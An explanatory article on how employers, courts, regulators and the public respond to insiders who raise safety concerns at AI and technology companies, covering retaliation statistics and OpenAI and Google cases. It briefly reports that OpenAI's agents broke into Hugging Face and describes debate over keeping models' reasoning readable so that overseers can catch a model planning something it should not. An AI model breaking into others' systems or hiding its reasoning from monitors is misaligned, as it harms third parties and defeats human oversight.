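# Public and institutional responses to insiders who disclose safety concerns at technology companies

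## What is an insider disclosure, and who responds to it?

An insider disclosure occurs when a current employee, former employee or contractor tells a manager, a government body or the press about a danger or a wrong they learned of through work. It tends to start arguments about both whether the danger is real and whether the person was right to reveal it. Employers, colleagues, judges, officials and newspaper readers all respond, and they apply different standards.

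### One skipped review, three channels

In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Microsoft and its partner OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new AI models for major risks before release. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had set up the process in 2021, "well ahead of regulation". Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress in OpenAI's governance division, says he heard that Microsoft never got the board's approval for the Indian test. He also says the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. The New York Times reported his account in June 2024, and the NZ Herald reprinted the article.

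An insider in his position has three routes, one of which is to raise the concern inside the company. In 2023 Kokotajlo told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company should "pivot to safety"; by his account, Altman claimed to agree and not much changed. The Times described that conversation as being about priorities in general and did not report whether he also raised the Indian test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that one OpenAI director heard of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

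Insiders who use the regulatory channel report to a government body. In this case it is hard to say which body that would have been, since two companies had promised a review that no AI regulation yet required. OpenAI insiders did go to a regulator in 2024, but with a different complaint. Their lawyers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about the contracts that kept staff quiet.

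The remaining channel is public disclosure. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, spoke to the Times and helped to organise an open letter. Microsoft's spokesman replied that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft has since confirmed that they used GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Until then, readers had to weigh Kokotajlo's second-hand account against a denial from the company that held the records.

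### What counts as whistleblowing

In *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 article, the management scholars Near and Miceli wrote that whistleblowing occurs when someone who belongs or used to belong to an organisation learns of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate" practices that the employer controls, and reports them to somebody who may have the power to do something about them. Researchers usually use this definition.

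The insider must lack the authority to stop the practice, because someone who can order the missing test has no need to blow the whistle. An auditor whose job is to report misconduct still counts as an insider. The recipient must be able to do something about the practice, so complaining to a friend doesn't qualify.

Earlier scholars disagreed about whether a complaint that stays inside the company qualifies. Near and Miceli counted it, reasoning that the organisation then learns that somebody knows about the practice and wants it to stop, which may be threatening enough. The question later mattered for policy. *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011) describes how American activists of the 1970s wanted to break through company secrecy because society had a right to know about risks to it. In the 1990s, policymakers in several countries came to prefer that people raise concerns internally,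 where a company could fix the fault without a scandal.

"Illegitimate" is the loosest word in Near and Miceli's definition. They took it from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation's authority rests on members and society accepting its actions as appropriate. Legitimacy is therefore, as they put it, "in the eye of the beholder", and the insider's judgement is the one that counts, whether or not it is correct. Kokotajlo's story fits the definition, but Microsoft ran the test, so the practice under his own employer's control was the joint board's failure to react.

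People often use the same name for leaking and reporting wrongdoing. A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever its content. An employee who sends next year's product plans to a gossip site has leaked without reporting any wrongdoing. One act can be both, and an employer has good reason to prefer the word "leak". OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024, officially for leaking a planning document to outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter post by Zvi from that June, retells Aschenbrenner's version. He says he sent the directors a memo about weak protection against espionage, received a formal warning for it, and was told at his dismissal that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. He also says he removed the confidential parts of the planning document before sharing it. OpenAI had not responded to his account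 when Zvi wrote.

Resigning with a public warning combines what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit (leaving) and voice (objecting). Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very powerful future systems, resigned in May 2024 and posted that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". His post criticized the company's priorities but identified no particular act that a regulator or director could investigate, so it is a borderline case under the definition, while Kokotajlo's claim about India clearly meets it.

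Near and Miceli excluded ordinary disagreement at work from whistle-blowing, such as suggestions for improving things that the organisation is entitled to do and the employee merely dislikes. The Sun Journal carried a 2024 report that OpenAI's testers squeezed the safety evaluations of its GPT-4o model into one week, despite complaints from staff. Many of the staff expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new testing protocol as an afterthought. Given the same facts, an employee who only thinks a week is too short is having an argument with a manager, while one who believes it makes the published protocol a sham, and tells the directors so, has started to blow the whistle.

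### Breaches of law, and dangers that break none

Near and Miceli group illegal and illegitimate practices together. Much whistleblower law distinguishes between them, and most of the later disputes about AI companies come from that distinction.

California, where most of the leading American AI developers have their headquarters, has a general statute that protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, to the government or within the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* (2025) gives an example of a disclosure the statute doesn't cover. Safety testers find that a model can, with a little coaxing, give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If no rule forbids the release, the statute does not protect a tester who takes the finding to the government. *The California Report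 on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, makes the same point about a case much like the Indian one, in which a company releases a model without following its own safety policy. The release may create a clear risk without breaking any law.

An official can check a reported breach against the text of the rule, but a report of a lawful danger requires the official to estimate a risk, perhaps one on which experts disagree, and to take the word of an employee whose employer has estimated it differently. This is a fair reason for caution about protecting such reports. In June 2024, the signatories of an open letter called for protecting people who publish confidential information about risks once other routes have failed. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, objected bluntly that such a policy would let safety staff disclose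 whatever they liked on their own judgement, and that some disclosures from AI laboratories could themselves be dangerous.

The signatories argue that in a new industry the serious risks are the ones nobody has regulated yet. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who advised them without charge, argued that employees are a line of defence that is lost if they cannot speak without punishment. The Institute for Law & AI takes roughly a middle position. It would protect reports of dangers that break no law, but where trade secrets are a concern, only if the report goes to a designated government office. That answers Achiam's worry about publication, but it doesn't help an insider if the office does not act on the report.

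Some laws already protect insiders who report a danger even if no law has been broken. Illinois protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, and federal law protects civil servants in similar terms. In 2025 California added a narrower protection for some staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A legal danger can also become an offence when the rules change. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. Before then, an engineer who complained about new cars without belts was reporting a danger but not an offence.

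### What outsiders cannot see

The Indian test left one public trace. Fortune (2023) found a November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum from a user whom a chatbot named Sydney had apparently told "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, though it resembled exchanges other users had months later. Nobody outside the two companies could have learned from the post that a safety board existed, that the product should have gone through the board, or that it had not.

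A finished AI product, such as a chatbot, generally looks the same to its user whether testers spent months or days on it. In April 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Developers publish only limited information about their safety work. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness, with an average of 47% on risks and 31% on what the companies do to reduce them. Rapid releases make it harder for outsiders to fill in what is missing, since a developer may release a model's successor before any outside researcher has finished studying the model.

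Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared the American statutes, writes that employees have "unique visibility" into these risks. They do, but an insider's view is also partial. Kokotajlo did not sit on the safety board and was repeating what others had told him. People elsewhere in the company may know something that makes an alarming fact harmless, or more serious.

### Who responds, and with what powers

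The employer acts first, and Near and Miceli distinguish its decision whether to stop the practice from its decision whether to punish the person who reported it. A company can fix the fault and still fire that person. A penalty imposed because of a disclosure is retaliation. Dismissal and demotion are the best-known forms, but a lawsuit or the loss of shares already earned can do more harm. Kokotajlo risked losing OpenAI equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, if he declined to sign the company's exit papers.

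People often confuse non-disclosure agreements with non-disparagement agreements. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing the company's confidential information, such as the fact that a review never took place. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism is based on public information. OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement clause. In May 2024, after the news site Vox reported on the papers, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity and would drop the clause.

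Trade secret law also restrains employees, even those who have signed no agreement. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, which can cover a great deal at an AI company. An employee who reveals one can be sued or prosecuted. A 2016 federal law makes an exception for telling an official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so employees who report a danger that breaks no law are again unprotected.

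Colleagues have less power than managers but are closer to the insider. They can corroborate the insider's account, as Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, did when he told The New Yorker that the Indian episode had been "kind of completely ignored". They can also disapprove, as Achiam did when he told the letter's signatories that they were damaging the trust that let laboratory staff talk freely about AI risk. Four people still employed at OpenAI signed that letter anonymously.

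Courts respond when the insider or the company sues. A judge can order compensation or reinstatement, and can refuse to enforce a secrecy contract that offends public policy. The outcome depends largely on whether the disclosure was protected activity, meaning a kind of disclosure that a statute forbids the employer to punish. This depends on both the subject and the recipient. California's general statute covers reports to the government or inside the company, and the Institute for Law & AI does not list the press among the statute's channels. The insider need not turn out to be correct. The usual test is reasonable belief, meaning that the person had good grounds given what they knew at the time. Under that test, Microsoft's denial would not have defeated a claim by Kokotajlo even if the denial had been true, but the claim might have failed because no law had been broken.

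Legislators decide which disclosures the law protects, and can void contracts that waive that protection. Regulators receive reports and can investigate them, and under a few American statutes they pay for valuable information. The SEC also brings charges against companies whose secrecy agreements make no exception for reporting to it.

The press and the public cannot reinstate an insider, but they can embarrass a company into changing course, as the Vox story did, or decide that the insider is not worth believing. *The Sound of Silence*, a research review by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, notes that such judgements rest mainly on the kind of misconduct reported and the motive people see behind the report. Specific details also matter. Platformer, a technology newsletter, was broadly sympathetic to the June letter in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers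 saying?* (2024) but found it short on specifics. Its writer counted one concrete complaint, the Indian test, which Microsoft was then denying, and suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers might have forbidden them to say more.

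## How often are insiders punished, and how good is the evidence?

Kokotajlo stood to lose his equity and Aschenbrenner lost his job, but two cases at one company are too few to estimate how often insiders face retaliation. Most published estimates range from about half to about four fifths of insiders. They come from lists of famous cases, interviews with people whose lawsuits succeeded, and surveys of ordinary employees. None covers technology companies alone, and each leaves out people whose experience would change the figure.

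### Thirty famous cases

Ethan Beri of Oxford University and Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND built the newest dataset to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI. Their paper, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), covers cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. One list was compiled by the Government Accountability Project, which works with American whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia's editors. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and the motive.

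The researchers left fields blank when they were unsure, so many of their results are ranges. At least 17 of the 30 people (57%) suffered retaliation, or 67% if every unclear case also involved it. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four people (13%) received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Disclosure harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. The researchers' example of a career that improved is Erin Brockovich, who never worked for the company she exposed, so the second range includes at least one person who wasn't an insider.

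At least 87% of the insiders appeared to have a moral motive, but a third also bore a grudge and 27% had some financial motive. Only 13% sought anonymity. Half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, as did over 80% of the last reports.

### Why 57–67% is not anyone's odds

Insiders must pass several filters to appear on such a list. They must decide to speak, which excludes those who stayed quiet out of fear. Their disclosure must succeed, since the lists include only successful ones. A journalist must then hear of it and think it worth a story, and someone must judge the story notable. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and that 47 whistleblowers received an award. Few of the other tipsters are likely to appear on any such list.

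The filters inflate the measured retaliation rate if punished insiders get through them more often than unpunished ones. Suppose that 10,000 insiders make a disclosure and employers punish 2,000 of them, a true rate of 20%. A dismissal makes a better news story than a quiet correction, so suppose also that 5% of the punished insiders reach the list and 1% of the others. The list then holds 100 punished insiders and 80 unpunished ones. A researcher who samples it perfectly will find a retaliation rate of about 56%.

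The list can also understate the rate of punishment. Suppose employers punish 7,000 of the 10,000 but settle with many of them on condition of silence, so that only 1% of the punished insiders reach the list, against 2% of the rest. The list then holds 70 punished insiders and 60 unpunished ones, a punishment rate of 54%. In general, if the true rate is r and punished insiders are k times as likely as others to reach the list, the rate on the list is rk / (rk + 1 − r). Nobody knows k, so a figure close to Beri and Baker's lower bound could arise if employers punished a fifth of insiders or if they punished more than two thirds.

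Drawing the 30 cases at random keeps the researchers from picking cases they like, but it doesn't remove any bias already in the lists. The small sample also adds chance error of up to 18 percentage points either way, even for describing the lists alone.

The bias towards famous cases affects some of the other results more predictably. Anonymous insiders are unlikely to become famous, so the 13% figure for anonymity is surely too low, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Anonymous insiders are also harder to punish, so leaving them out raises the retaliation rate. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording earlier, failed attempts to report and by looking at colleagues who kept quiet. They also argue that studies without this bias likewise found that insiders move towards outside recipients over time and often have moral motives. This reasonably supports those two findings, but they offer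 no such check for the retaliation rate.

### Insiders who sued drug companies

*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) avoids the bias towards famous cases but not the bias towards successful ones. It started from 17 federal fraud cases that drug manufacturers settled between January 2001 and March 2009. These were *qui tam* cases, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and gets a share of the money recovered. The researchers identified 42 whistleblowers and interviewed 26 of them about their motives and experiences, for a median of 40 minutes. Twenty-two were employees of the company they accused.

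Of those 22 insiders, 18 (82%) said the company had pressured them in response to their complaints. The pressure included firing, intimidation and blackballing, according to HealthDay's *For Drug Company Whistleblowers, Hardship Often Follows* (2010). At least eight described devastating financial losses, and only two still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after the settlement. The four outsiders in the sample reported no such problems, which suggests that the damage came from being an employee rather than from the strain of a lawsuit.

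All 26 eventually received money, with a median of $3 million after fees and taxes. If the Justice Department declines to join a case, the case may stay sealed, and a court often dismisses it. The study could not include the insiders behind those failed cases, who went through many of the same hardships without the payout. It therefore makes insiders' financial outcomes look better than they are. It's less clear whether the 82% is too high or too low. Sixteen of the 42 whistleblowers gave no interview, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk.

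Eighteen of the 22 drug-company insiders had first tried to fix the problem inside the company. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports went straight outside. This is probably because of the lists the cases came from, since an internal memo that works never becomes a news story. A fifth of the 30 cases also come from intelligence, where the famous insiders are often people who leaked to the press. In the SEC's 2021 financial year, over 75% of the insiders who received awards had raised the matter internally first, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer knew. That is closer to the drug-company result. *Trust @Work* (2026), by Outten & Golden, a firm that represents whistleblowers, quotes the SEC figure.

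The interviewees most often named integrity as their motive (11 of 26), followed by justice and public safety (7 each) and protecting themselves from blame (5). All 26 said that the reward had not motivated them. Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm that defends companies in such suits, found this "difficult to accept" and pointed to Ven-a-Care, which had received $155.6 million in shares of settlements. But Ven-a-Care is a small company, not an employee, so its payments are poor evidence about insiders. Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010), also by defense lawyers, dismissed the study as a summary of 26 conversations.

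A person who has just collected $3 million has good reason to say that money didn't matter. It is better evidence that only six of the interviewees said they had set out to use the reward law. The others said they had gone to a lawyer for some other reason, such as unfair treatment at work, or filed suit because family or friends encouraged them. Beri and Baker made a better check by looking at several people's accounts of each case. They found only one person for whom money might have been the sole motive, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud and was not an insider. But only four of the 30 people they studied used a legal route that could have paid them, so their data can't show how many more people would come forward for a reward.

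Researchers keep returning to these lawsuits because employees matter a great deal to detecting fraud, at least where the law pays them to report it. KFF Health News, summarising Kesselheim and Studdert's review of 379 health care fraud cases, reported that whistleblowers start 90% of the Justice Department's cases of that kind. Almashat et al., writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that whistleblower cases accounted for 9% of what drug companies paid the government in settlements and penalties from 1991 to 2000, and 67% from 2001 to 2010. However, these studies cover only detected fraud, so they leave out insiders who gave up, and they don't measure punishment.

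### Asking employees directly

Surveys of the whole workforce can include people who reported misconduct whether or not their cases became public. The longest series comes from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American non-profit that has surveyed employees since 1994. Its latest American results, in *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), come from an online survey of 2,845 employees of for-profit companies between August 2022 and January 2023. Of these employees, 46% had observed misconduct, and 64% of those observers reported it. Among those who reported it, 49% perceived retaliation afterwards, compared with 66% in 2020. The 49% figure is based on about 840 people, so its margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, rather than the 1.8 that ECI gives for the full sample.

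This removes the bias towards famous cases, but it measures a much wider range of reports and retaliation. ECI's list of misconduct includes theft, favouritism in hiring and breaches of the internet policy, along with bribery and environmental violations. The most common form of retaliation was being ignored by other employees. Someone who reported a colleague's petty theft and believed coworkers ignored them because of it would count the same as an engineer who told a regulator that a product could kill people. The 49% does not show how differently the two fared.

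Employees can misjudge whether they were punished for reporting a concern. They may blame an ordinary bad review on their report, or never learn that reporting was the reason they missed a promotion. ECI also surveyed only people working at least 20 hours a week, which excluded insiders who had been fired and had not yet found another job. The survey therefore leaves out some of the people who suffered most, while a list of famous cases probably overrepresents them.

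ECI's figures are not a reliable guide to how retaliation has changed over time. Its reports have given at least three figures for American retaliation in 2020. EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), a tribal government bulletin, repeats the original 79%. ECI's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) gives 71%, and the 2024 report gives 66%. The 2024 report covers only for-profit companies, which may explain part of the difference. IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012) reported 22% from the same series, up from 15% two years before. A rise from 15% to 79% in about a decade, followed by a fall to 49%, would be an extraordinary change in how American managers behave. Changes in ECI's questions about retaliation and in the firms that collect its data probably explain much of it.

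The global report covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. The median retaliation rate across countries was 46%, with Brazil at 30% and India at 74%. Differences that large may partly reflect what people in each country regard as retaliation.

Past ECI research found that employees who report to more places are more likely to face retaliation, which bears on insiders who go outside their company. ECI's explanation is that employees don't need to report again when a company acts quickly. It's also possible that retaliation comes first and drives people to the next channel, as it did for a drug company employee who told Kesselheim and colleagues that a demotion had decided the matter. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

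### Surveys with a sponsor

Many commonly cited figures come from organisations that benefit when employers or employees worry about retaliation. The figures may still be accurate, but this interest affects which questions the organisations ask and which answers they emphasise.

- Deloitte paid for ECI's 2024 American report, and KPMG supported the survey in 12 Latin American countries. Both firms sell compliance advice, and the American report recommends that companies continue to invest in compliance programmes.
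- Outten & Golden commissioned a survey of 1,051 employed American adults in November 2025. A third said that fear of negative consequences would prevent them from reporting issues at work. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), the press release, led with that result. In the same survey, 73% said they would feel comfortable reporting unethical or illegal conduct to management. The survey measured fear, and it did not ask how many people had suffered retaliation.
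- Klokner (2026), in *Retaliation Against Compliance Officers*, presents a survey on the Compliance Week site under a label stating that the vendor Case IQ commissioned and paid for it, and that the site's editorial staff had no role.
- Ethisphere's *Ethics & Compliance Data Trends 2025* (2025) draws on more than 1.2 million employee responses, but from only 98 companies. Ethisphere also runs the "World's Most Ethical Companies" award, and companies that compete for such an award are unlikely to be typical. A million answers don't correct for that.

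Survey results on retaliation can depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it. In the *Global Integrity Report* by the accountancy and consulting firm EY, four in ten board members said that they had faced retaliation after an issue was reported or had seen someone else suffer for reporting, compared with 16% of employees. The question combines respondents' own experience with what they saw happen to others, so neither figure is a retaliation rate for insiders. The figure for board members may be higher simply because they hear about more cases.

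### No figures for technology companies

Nobody appears to have published a retaliation rate for technology companies, let alone for AI developers. ECI's American report breaks its results down by work location (at home, on site or on the road), not by industry. The latest case in Beri and Baker's sample dates from 2020, before ChatGPT's release, and the most common industries in the sample are intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on whistleblower policy for AI, which takes a more theoretical approach.

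The retaliation rate for AI insiders is unknown, and could be higher or lower than the rate for whistleblowers in general. Beri and Baker suggest that AI insiders have more to lose, because they give up unusually well-paid careers in a small industry where people know one another. But a sought-after AI researcher can probably find another job more easily than a drug company sales representative could, at least while employers are competing for staff. Without data to test either argument, it is a mistake to treat the finding that two thirds of whistleblowers suffer retaliation as a forecast for AI employees, or to assume that few of them will suffer it.

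A survey could fill some of the gap. If AI employees observed and reported misconduct at the rates ECI found, 1,000 respondents would include about 290 who had reported it, enough to estimate the retaliation rate to within about six percentage points. But most of those reports would concern everyday misconduct. The number of people who have told anyone outside a frontier developer about a danger to the public may be too small for a percentage to be meaningful.

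Employers have better records than any pollster because they know who complained and what happened afterwards to that person's pay, duties and job. ECI already advises companies to track the careers of employees who report misconduct. If an AI developer did this and let an outside auditor publish the totals, the count would include insiders who were not punished and never made the news.

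## How do technology employers respond?

The methods technology companies use against insiders are fairly well recorded, sometimes in documents the companies wrote themselves. An employer can use a contract to keep departing employees quiet, dismiss an insider and give another reason, search the insider's messages, contradict the insider in public, or give in. Many of the best-documented recent cases come from OpenAI. Journalists watch it closely and many of its former staff are willing to talk, so its prominence here doesn't show that it behaves worse than its competitors.

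### Contracts that keep leavers quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a general release, which gave up their legal claims against the company. It contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and, according to Vox, a term that forbade signers to reveal that the clause existed. Severance deals often include something similar, but the employer usually pays extra for it, and a leaver who refuses is no worse off. OpenAI's terms put pay that the leaver had already earned at risk. Much of that pay was equity that had vested, or become the employee's own after a period of service. The equity documents let the company cancel a leaver's vested holding or exclude the leaver from the occasional sales at which staff could turn equity into cash. Because OpenAI's shares traded on no exchange, equity that its owner couldn't sell in those sales was worth little in practice.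 In two cases that Vox examined, the leaver had seven days to sign.

Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's terms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the refusal a gamble, since he could not know whether OpenAI would take the money. His refusal also made the terms public, because only someone who had turned them down could safely describe them. Signers had promised not to mention the terms, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had signed away the right to make any.

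The day after Vox's first article, Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that his signature was on the papers that gave the company this power. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI had told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing most of them from the non-disparagement clause. According to VCPOST's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024), this reversal made possible the open letter that Kokotajlo and others published in June. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, later wrote to Altman about the "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of what OpenAI had done.

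OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's equity doesn't show that the clause had no effect, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that nearly everyone obeys. In July 2024 a co-founder of Anthropic, a rival developer, acknowledged that some of Anthropic's past agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

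By November 2026 the dispute over contracts had reached Google. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reported that AI researchers there wanted the company to drop terms that they said could silence warnings. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* described the obstacle as non-disclosure agreements. This request is harder to grant than the one OpenAI faced, because a company loses little by giving up a ban on criticism but has ordinary commercial reasons to keep a ban on sharing confidential information. Researchers often can't explain a danger without some of that information.

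### Dismissal on another ground

In December 2020, Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's AI ethics team. She and several colleagues had written a paper about the risks of very large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They argued that the models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from text on the web, and write fluently enough that readers trust text nobody has checked. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a leaving date. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

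Google explained Gebru's departure in three ways, only one of which concerned the paper she wanted to publish. It said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. It also pointed to an email she had sent to an internal group, criticising its record on diversity and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about it. A manager called the email inconsistent with what Google expected of its managers. Finally, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and had been submitted for review a day before its deadline instead of two weeks. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. The paper came out the following March and had far more readers than a conference paper on ethics normally gets.

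OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 involved fewer disputed facts. He agrees that he shared the planning document, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* says three outsiders received it. But he disputes that this was the real reason. Besides the security memo to the directors, Zvi lists as a possible reason his refusal to sign the November 2023 staff letter calling on the board to resign after it removed Altman. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. Even if Aschenbrenner broke a rule, an outsider may not know whether OpenAI would have fired a colleague with fewer enemies for the same thing.

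In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. She flatly denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower laws, conclude that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation. They are probably right, but this also means they can't show that she was fired for raising concerns.

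### Searching an insider's messages

Two months after Gebru left, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with her. The press reported that Mitchell had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said its review had found several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Both descriptions could be true of the same files. Insiders who expect retaliation need documents to prove it, but copying those documents gives the employer a separate reason to dismiss them.

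Companies have long been able to read what staff write on company systems, but OpenAI's investigation in September 2026 extended to the personal phones of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is the Hindustan Times article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

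The dispute began over whether AI models should keep writing out their reasoning. Many current models do this before they answer, and people can read the reasoning to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni co-led a paper arguing that developers should keep this reasoning readable. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI and other developers. In summer 2026, staff at several companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer but write less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

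By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

Meanwhile OpenAI was dealing with a security scandal. In July a large group of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, conduct a limited inquiry, and Korbak became METR's main technical contact. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR then hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal system and on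 Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Greenblatt was therefore both an authorised investigator of the July attack and an outside campaigner against the kind of model design OpenAI most wanted to keep secret. Any private conversation with him could have been about either subject or both.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the reporting confused. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings,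 all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

OpenAI added to its explanation over the next fortnight. It first accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October its research leaders posted a longer statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. They said that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published the day before, and that the company never dismisses anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), and repeated violations going beyond the work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's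 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). None of these statements names a document, a date or a recipient.

Each of the three gives a different account of what OpenAI told them.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said about it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are standard security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the sole reason |
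| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups, and disappearing messages | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed sensitive details first | The violations went beyond work with outside evaluators |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

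All three fired researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes a company statement that the three broke its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. OpenAI's position on Wang is the hardest to follow. If her access was acceptable, the complaint must concern how she handled the information, and OpenAI hasn't said what she did with it.

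In their four-page letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers asked the company to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside it, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its safety staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They spent little space on getting their jobs back. They feared that OpenAI would use their case to cut METR off, which it has not done so far. OpenAI announced in October that it had run a trial with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, though METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. In December 2026 *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, noted an OpenAI announcement that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. That counts against the researchers' fear, but the redactions suggest that access could still be narrower than they wanted. The dismissals stayed in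 dispute, and at the end of October twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### Why outsiders can't settle the cause

A dismissal is retaliation only if the employer would have kept the person had they not made the disclosure. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people look for clues, usually starting with the timing. Korbak had spent months raising concerns about the loss of readable reasoning, and he believes OpenAI fired him for doing so.

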